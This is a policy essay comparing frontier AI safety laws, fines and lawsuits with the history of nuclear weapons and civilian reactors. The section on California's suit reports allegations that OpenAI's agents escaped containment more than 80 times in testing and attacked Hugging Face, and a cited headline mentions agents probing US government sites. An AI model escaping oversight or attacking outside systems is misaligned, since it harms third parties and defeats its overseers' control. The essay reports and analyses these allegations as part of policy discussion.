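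The RAISE Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs. This is weaker than a licensing requirement, because the statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the law gives no safety grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office could make the filing more demanding by writing rules that require further information.

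Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. As in California, a developer must publish its transparency report before or at release and has 30 days to publish and justify a change to its framework, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). As in New York, the developer must report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the three states' laws as an emerging national standard for transparency.

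From 2028, Illinois's law will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its framework requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The law screens auditors for conflicts of interest and requires publication of the audit report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor might catch a fault that outsiders can't see, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. But auditors will mostly compare a company's conduct with rules the company wrote, and an annual audit may come months after a release.

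The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. They may want their rivals to face the same duties, but their support also suggests that they don't expect the law to slow them down much.

### The ban that New York dropped

Legislators in California and New York have passed much stricter rules, and neither state kept them. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a RAISE bill with a similar ban. That bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban as a key difference from SB 53.

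Under the ban, Larkfield could have followed its own framework perfectly and still broken the law if the framework allowed an unreasonable risk. Under an earlier draft published by the New York State Senate, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation, and fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The draft also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except when the use was for developing that model or testing models. The ban would arguably have covered using one model to build the next, so the bill could have restricted a company's internal work as well as what it sells.

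Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. The new text dropped the ban and the wider definition of deployment. It also left out audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Nobody knows whether the ban would have delayed a model. "Unreasonable" is vague, and no official would have checked a model before release, so developers would have made the first judgement themselves, though they would have had to consider how a court might later see it. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that an industry group, the AI Alliance Association, argued that developers can't foresee every harm and that companies would probably not offer advanced models in New York. If that was true, the ban would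 have restricted releases, though only in one state. But a lobby group loses nothing if such a prediction is wrong, and New York is a large market to give up.

### What Europe can block

The EU AI Act imposes duties that don't depend on a company's own promises. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

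A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it reaches the European market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies define acceptable risk themselves, but the European Commission can disagree.

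The Commission can demand documents, test a model and ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company that refuses. These powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply, so a fine was unlikely in the first few months.

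European privacy regulators have delayed AI products. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not seen an assessment of the privacy risks. Google released Bard in the EU a month later. That spring, Italy's privacy regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes.

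The Bard case shows that a disclosure duty can delay a launch when a regulator is waiting for the document and can act if the developer doesn't provide it. But people elsewhere could use Bard and ChatGPT throughout. A regional delay does little to reduce the risk from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since the user, the developer and the victims may all be outside the region.

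| Law | Needed by the release date | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine | Enforcer | Can it block a model as too dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and transparency report | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same, plus a disclosure statement | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general; a new state office | No |
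| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Framework and transparency report | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and safeguards; a model report under the code | 2 to 15 days under the code, by type of harm | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Yes, in the EU |

### What a fine is worth

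Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes in enough to cover California's maximum fine for one violation in eight minutes, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois in 23 minutes. The $30 million fine in an earlier draft of New York's law would have taken about four hours. Europe's maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual revenue, or eleven days' worth. The Commission bases it on the previous year's revenue, so the fine is smaller relative to current revenue for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

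A fine changes a company's decision only if the expected penalty is larger than the profit from going ahead:

chance of a fine × size of the fine > extra profit per day × days of delay avoided

Suppose Larkfield would make an extra $2 million a day from its new model and needs another 30 days to finish the promised filter. It would gain $60 million by breaking its promise, so even a certain fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it. If the chance of a fine were one in two, the fine would have to exceed $120 million to deter it. If Larkfield had $10 billion in annual revenue, it could be fined up to $300 million under the European rule, and it would wait if it expected the Commission to impose the maximum.

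The comparison leaves out some of the cost of breaking the law. SB 53 sets its maximum fine "per violation" without explaining how to count violations, so a court might find several in one release. A company officially found to have ignored its own safety rules could also lose customers, and the finding could help plaintiffs in other cases. These losses are probably larger than the fines, but they depend on somebody discovering the breach.

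### The incentive to promise less

A law that makes a company follow its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers are choosing between two drafts. One promises that Larkfield will not release a model until an outside laboratory confirms that the filter stops 99 per cent of attacks. The other promises "appropriate safeguards". While frameworks were voluntary, breaking the stricter promise would only have embarrassed the company. Now it could lead to a lawsuit. The vaguer promise is almost impossible to break, so the lawyers will recommend it.

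The best evidence that companies respond in this way is Anthropic's decision to keep its legal duties separate from its more ambitious, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei defended the separation by citing flexibility, which is roughly what a company with this incentive would be expected to want. Anthropic also dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

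The timing is only limited evidence that SB 53 prompted the change. Anthropic gave other reasons for it, and companies were already loosening their frameworks before the bill became law in September 2025. Anthropic had narrowed its security standard that May, and since April OpenAI's framework had included its exception for when rivals are careless. Competition alone could explain these changes.

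Separating the documents may also protect Anthropic less than it hopes. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". California's attorney general could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy meets this definition, whatever Anthropic calls it. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies to every document a company publishes, but it wouldn't stop a company from sincerely making a promise and later withdrawing it.

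Defenders of these laws can point out that a covered company must address all ten topics and publicly justify any material change. It can't simply publish nothing, as many signatories of the Seoul pledge did. New York requires detail, which should make empty phrases riskier, and auditors in Illinois may object if a company's rules are too vague to check. Strict policies also attract customers and recruits, which gives companies another reason to promise a lot.

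Another problem with the objection is that if a $1 million fine is too small to make a company keep a promise, it should also be too small to make the company delete one. The incentive must therefore come mostly from the wider consequences of being caught, such as bad publicity and other lawsuits.

The laws probably raise the standard of the least careful companies but discourage the most careful ones from putting their best promises in a legal document. Legislators could reduce the second effect by requiring notice before a company weakens its framework. If a change took effect 90 days after publication, Larkfield couldn't drop the filter the day before a launch. It would have to follow the old rule for that model or wait 90 days, by which time the filter would be ready.

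### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court, mostly over what the company did before releasing its models. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company instead deliberately removed safeguards during training and testing, used a flawed test environment, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

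The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. It says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. He said that the company takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general. The state disputes the last point. It served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and complains that OpenAI has produced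 little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the attorney general has to sue to find out what happened, the summaries that companies send the state under SB 53 must contain little useful information.

The complaint's title page cites two older California laws but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the other is a section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. SB 53 could still play a part, because breaking another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state is asking the court for an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The older laws allow for injunctions, while SB 53 provides only for fines against a developer that breaks its framework.

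The penalties could also be much larger if a court counted OpenAI's statements to customers as separate violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations would cost at most $200,000. But courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

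Public nuisance cases can take a long time. A lawsuit by California counties and cities against paint companies that had promoted lead paint despite knowing its dangers took about 19 years to settle, for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI cancelled one version of Astra and released its successor within two months. Unless the court issues an early order, a judgment will probably concern models that OpenAI stopped using years before.

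Florida's attorney general challenged a release more directly in a suit filed in June 2026, contending that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, seeking to stop the whole industry. Their evidence includes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The nonprofits agree with the companies' warnings.

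This is the most direct attempt to use developers' warnings as legal grounds for stopping them. It faces difficulties that California's suit doesn't. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, although California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it spent resources responding to a harmful practice. Judges may also hesitate to halt an industry over a future danger when legislators have chosen to require only disclosure.

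Even if both suits fail, they may change what companies publish. A developer could make its testing match its statements, which is presumably what California wants. It could also tell its executives to say less about catastrophe and its staff to describe safeguards more vaguely. SB 53 limits how much a developer can hold back, since the developer must still publish its risk assessments.

### Waiting periods and the power to block

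Congress is considering bills that would control releases directly. Three major proposals were pending in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

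Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, because a developer would need approval before launching an advanced model. Under SB 53, Larkfield can launch without approval, and someone else has to show afterward that it broke a rule, whereas under an approval system it would have to satisfy the regulator first. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block models without setting binding federal safety standards, so a developer would find it harder to predict what the regulator would object to.

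The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as limiting the pace of progress. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and developers now release new models every few months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

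Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Researchers could keep using the old model during the wait, so the next model would be delayed by 20 to 30 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and by 30 to 45 days if it makes research twice as fast.

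A waiting period has some advantages over the power to block a release. Officials don't have to decide how dangerous a model is, and every company faces the same delay, so none loses its lead to an American rival by complying. The waiting period also applies to internal use, which the state laws barely cover. But someone has to decide which models are "significantly" more powerful, and a company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Inspectors would also need the company's usage records to check that its researchers were waiting.

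Giving a regulator the power to block releases has its own risks. A regulator with too few experts might approve whatever a company submits, or take so long that it delays models that would help defenders find security flaws. Officials could also use the power to favour a company they like. These are reasons to design the regulator carefully, with deadlines and a right of appeal, but a disclosure law still can't replace it. Officials have nothing to enforce under the state laws if a company honestly reports that its model is dangerous and its own framework permits the release.

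President Trump is the largest obstacle. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026 he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill has not passed even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it. If Trump vetoed a bill that let officials block models, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

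## What does nuclear weapons research teach, and where does the comparison fail?

When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, he recommended an international institution to govern AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Several physicists in or near the project saw the danger years before the first explosion. They tried to keep discoveries secret, calculated whether a bomb could destroy the world and asked the government to hold back the finished weapon, and one of them quit.

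### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled to England from the Nazis, realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If a neutron made an atom emit two neutrons, those could hit two more atoms, which would emit four, and so on. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought secrecy was contrary to science and suspected him of wanting money from the patent. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

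In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both thought they were being cautious. Fermi thought a bomb would probably never work and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume that it would work and take precautions. AI developers have much the same disagreement when test results are unclear.

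Letters and cables between Szilard and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, show that the attempt at secrecy began tentatively. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold papers, and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. Joliot received no cable, and in March his team published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

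The Columbia physicists had found the same result but asked their journal to delay printing it. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would hold the papers back and laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers.

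Joliot refused, for several reasons that Weart describes. He believed in open science, and he needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power research. He doubted that every laboratory would obey an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees with no official standing. A mistaken news report also made it look as though Americans had already published the key result. Later in April he wrote to Szilard that he agreed with a pact in principle but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work, which is similar to Anthropic's condition for slowing down.

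On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and some in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. One of them, George Thomson, later chaired the British committee whose 1941 report persuaded American officials that a bomb was practical. The failure to keep the secret therefore helped start the American project as well as the German one.

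Szilard had more success at keeping results secret in 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, sided with Szilard. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on it and tried to use a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. That summer, without government involvement, Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which withheld the sensitive ones. Breit promised authors that they could eventually publish with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

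War had made secrecy acceptable, and Breit's scheme made it easier because nobody had to give up credit for a discovery. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. Secrecy did not slow the Americans, who kept working with the results they withheld. AI developers likewise don't slow themselves down by keeping research from their competitors, even when they have a good safety reason.

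### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled working on the problem and finding ignition incredibly unlikely. He thought Teller was convinced very quickly, and that Oppenheimer was convinced when he returned.

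The physicists could settle the question because it came down to comparing two quantities. Fusing nuclei release energy, while hot electrons lose it as radiation. A fire can spread only if

energy released by fusion > energy lost as radiation

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin worked this out in more detail at Los Alamos. Where they were unsure of a value, they chose the more dangerous one. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react almost every time they collide. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, although at a little over 100 billion degrees the margin fell to a factor of about 1.6. No planned bomb could heat enough air to close to that temperature. They still called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. The surviving version of their report dates from 1946, the year after the first test,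 and the government kept it classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

The famous figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck. In 1959 she reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about that. She wrote that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. Bethe told him through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier written that Buck misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

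Kent thinks Compton probably did say something of the kind, because Compton never corrected Buck. If so, three in a million was the highest chance of ending mankind that one powerful scientist would accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance amounts to 6,900 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Compton's limit would also be the closest thing in the Manhattan Project to an if-then commitment. He told Buck it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind, but his limit, like Anthropic's old promise to pause, was never tested.

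There is no sign that the scare delayed the project. It did lead to careful calculations, which many warnings do not. But insiders did the calculations and decided how much risk was acceptable, and the public could check neither. Kent proposes that people agree on risk limits well before a dangerous experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it. AI developers follow the advice on timing by publishing capability thresholds in advance, but their own executives decide how much risk is acceptable.

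In Germany the same fear reached Hitler. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" to hear it. But Speer and the physicists also expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials were needed elsewhere. These practical reasons were probably enough on their own to end the bomb project.

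### After the German threat had gone

Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. In the autumn of 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb project to deter. He left the project that December. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, as saying that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for this reason and that he kept quiet about it under threat of deportation.

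Work continued without Rotblat, and the first test, Trinity, took place seven months later. One of Belfield's readers pointed out that Rotblat's colleagues had access to the same information. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that some had stayed to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan or feared for their careers. One scientist's departure could hardly stop a project that employed well over 100,000 people, particularly if he couldn't tell the others why he was leaving.

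Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven, led by James Franck and including Szilard, argued in the Franck Report against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Martin and Halina note in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the report foresaw much of the Cold War, including an arms race and the difficulty of international control. Later that month four senior scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could therefore follow expert advice while ignoring the Franck Report.

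Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, which 70 scientists signed. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and to consider his moral responsibility even then. Belfield blames James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, for keeping the petition from Truman. In the more usual account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed it and sent it on to the War Department only on 1 August. The order to drop the bomb had gone out a week earlier, and Truman almost certainly never saw the petition.

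Diplomacy also set the timetable, because Truman was due to start talks with Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam on 17 July. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) explains that if the project had postponed Trinity, Truman would have begun negotiating without knowing whether the United States had a working bomb. Groves did delay the test by an hour and a half on the morning of 16 July because of a thunderstorm. During the delay, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

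### What carries over to AI

The clearest danger common to nuclear weapons and AI development is rushing to beat a rival that isn't in the race. Belfield points out that Germany gave up on a crash programme in June 1942, six months before the Americans achieved their first chain reaction. The United States spent up to 0.4 per cent of its national income a year on the bomb, and he thinks this may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The United States overestimated a rival again in the late 1950s, when its intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By 1961 they had found four, while the United States had about 40.

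Belfield's readers raised two good objections, which Belfield largely accepts. Nobody could be sure in 1939 what Germany would do, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that starting the project was reasonable. Governments have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949. We can't tell from a few striking cases which error is more common.

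AI companies know that they have rivals, because the rivals sell their models, but they know much less about what those rivals are developing or whether they would agree to slow down. Good information would not always encourage restraint. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who knows that a rival is close takes more risks. The Allies' discovery that Germany had no bomb project should have encouraged restraint, since it removed their original reason for hurrying, but almost everyone kept working on the bomb.

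That momentum may be the most important lesson. By 1945 the project had acquired new reasons to continue, including the war with Japan, the two billion dollars already spent and Truman's talks at Potsdam. AI companies acquire such reasons too. Anthropic's founders wanted a careful developer at the frontier, but the company now also has shareholders, and enormous computing bills that it would still have to pay if all its rivals slowed down.

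Experts in both fields have issued warnings without being able to act on them. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why Szilard and his colleagues had so little influence. Langosco accepts that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in, but is less sure of the report's bolder claim that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions.

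AI offers a partial test of that claim, because some of the people giving the warnings also run the companies. The Chicago scientists had to send their petition through Groves. Dario Amodei comes closer to combining Szilard's role with Groves's, since he warns about the risks and can delay a model himself. His decisions have so far led to the six-week delay and some restrictions on release and internal use. He has more power than Szilard had but, unlike Szilard, faces competitors and investors. Anthropic's researchers can object or resign but can't stop a launch, so their position is much like that of the Chicago scientists.

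### Where the comparison fails

**A state project and private companies.** The American government paid for the bomb, owned it and could have cancelled it with a single order. Martin and Halina thought that probably only a rich state at war could spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project, about $30 billion in today's money. Anthropic has since raised well over twice that from a single sale of shares. Private ownership makes it harder for a company to hold back by itself, because it loses revenue while its rivals continue. It also gives outsiders more ways to intervene, because courts can hear cases against a company and legislators can regulate it. Staff can leave for a competitor, whereas Rotblat's colleagues worked under military secrecy in wartime.

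The Manhattan Project had one customer, the American government, which wanted the weapon as soon as possible. AI companies serve millions of people and businesses, many of whom would refuse a model that lies or disobeys instructions. These customers encourage restraint when a fault would hurt them, but they have much less reason to reject a model that works well for them and could help a stranger build a weapon. AI Frontiers notes that companies also profit from making their models widely available. For catastrophic risks, the mass market probably makes restraint harder.

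Short delays are much easier for an AI company than they were for the Manhattan Project, because a company that postpones its next model can still sell the last one. An unfinished atomic bomb is useless, so the project had little to show for its money until the first test in July 1945. This difference helps explain why the 2026 delays in AI releases lasted days or weeks. A lasting halt is harder for AI, because there may be no single moment when everyone can see that the next step is the dangerous one. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that American aircraft could detect the first Soviet bomb by collecting radioactive particles, but nobody has an equivalent way to detect the arrival of an AI that surpasses humans at everything.

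Knowing how to build a bomb was only part of the task. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on engineering, including huge plants for producing uranium and plutonium. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) compares these materials to the scarce chips needed to train a leading AI model. But once a company publishes a model, anyone can copy it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. AI Frontiers adds that smugglers have got large numbers of chips past export controls and that better methods reduce the number a developer needs. A company that expects others to catch up anyway will see less reason to wait.

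The ease of copying can also be a reason to delay, since anyone who steals a model's weights gets the product of the whole training run. Anthropic postponed its training run partly for this reason. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extraordinary secrecy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build very powerful systems. Ord expects key ideas to leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, leaving the leading developer little time to finish the safety work.

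Physicists knew which reactions might ignite the atmosphere, so they could deliberately overestimate each danger and still calculate that a nuclear explosion would not set it alight. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate whether a model will deceive its developers, so METR could offer only a best guess about the misalignment risk from Anthropic's models.

This uncertainty makes restraint harder at present because developers mostly judge their own evidence. It would favour restraint if they had to prove to someone else that their models were safe.

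Their leaders also accept much larger stated risks than Compton did. The low end of Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, 10 per cent, is about 33,000 times Compton's supposed limit. The two numbers measure different things, since Compton's concerned a single project and Amodei's covers everything that all developers might do. Compton could also have prevented the risk by stopping, whereas Amodei argues that other companies would carry on without him. But these differences can hardly explain all of a gap this large.

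The Franck Report was secret before Hiroshima, so the public could not read it and Congress could not debate it. AI companies publish their warnings, so lawmakers can quote them and plaintiffs can use them in court. This is probably the most hopeful difference, because it ought to make restraint easier. But publication doesn't guarantee a reaction. Kent notes that when Buck told readers in 1959 that scientists had supposedly gambled with the planet, no controversy followed. Investors in 2026 also bought AI companies' shares after reading about existential risk.

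### Is the comparison worth making?

Hatz makes the fullest case for the comparison. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history and found that many of them don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others use nuclear history to show what would fail, or that governments once seriously considered radical proposals. Differences can also be instructive. For instance, if inspectors can track uranium but not copies of a program, an AI treaty may have to control chips rather than software.

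AI Frontiers rejects the comparison altogether, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon and that imitating nuclear treaties takes time away from practical regulation. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which also developed piecemeal in private hands. They have a point about the technology, but their essay also concedes that nuclear scientists failed to control how others used their work. That failure is the part of the comparison that bears on whether warnings change anything. The effect of a warning depends on how organisations treat their experts, which may be similar even where the technologies differ.

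Others find the comparison most useful for international agreements, though they disagree about what it teaches. Klyman and Piliero think nuclear treaties were easier because a clear line separates peaceful from military uses. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay. Governments negotiated that line over many years. If she is right, the lack of an obvious line between safe and dangerous AI is a reason to start negotiating one.

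The boldest attempt at control was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. An international authority would have controlled uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans offered to give up their bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, and the plan failed. Hatz's review gives several explanations, including the early Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and the Soviet belief that the plan would lock in America's lead.

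Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Developers that will slow down only if their rivals verifiably do so could end up in the same position. China might also see an AI agreement as an attempt to preserve America's lead, especially if the United States kept its chip export controls during the talks, as Amodei proposes. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limiting the number of nuclear states. They doubt that the major powers yet have a similar understanding about AI.

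Klyman and Piliero suggest more modest steps that would not require anyone to give up a lead. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and governments could notify each other of AI incidents or the start of large training runs. These notices would give each side better information about the other, which the Manhattan Project's scientists lacked for most of the war, but they would not delay a model. A full international authority would take longer to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Sam Altman has cited as a precedent for AI, opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. By then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs.

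## Do other industries offer a better comparison?

In 1957, the American government published an estimate of the damage an accident at a civilian power reactor could do. Private companies were then deciding whether to build reactors, so they resembled AI developers more closely than the Manhattan Project did. Chemical manufacturers and biologists have also disclosed dangers or promised restraint, and economists have compared thousands of chemical factories to see whether doing so made a difference.

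### A reactor study and a cap on liability

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, considered the worst possible accident at a typical reactor. The study assumed the reactor was 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter. It estimated that such an accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The commission thought this extremely unlikely but had no proper way to calculate the probability. Guesses from the experts it consulted ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

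Electricity companies feared that one accident would bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Rather than wait, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. The Act added $500 million of government money and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. Victims would have had to bear any losses above the cap themselves or ask Congress for help.

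The companies then built their reactors, and there is unusually good evidence that liability would have kept some of them from doing so if Congress had not capped it. When the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, it accepted a lower court's finding that Duke Power would probably have been unable to complete two nuclear plants without the act.

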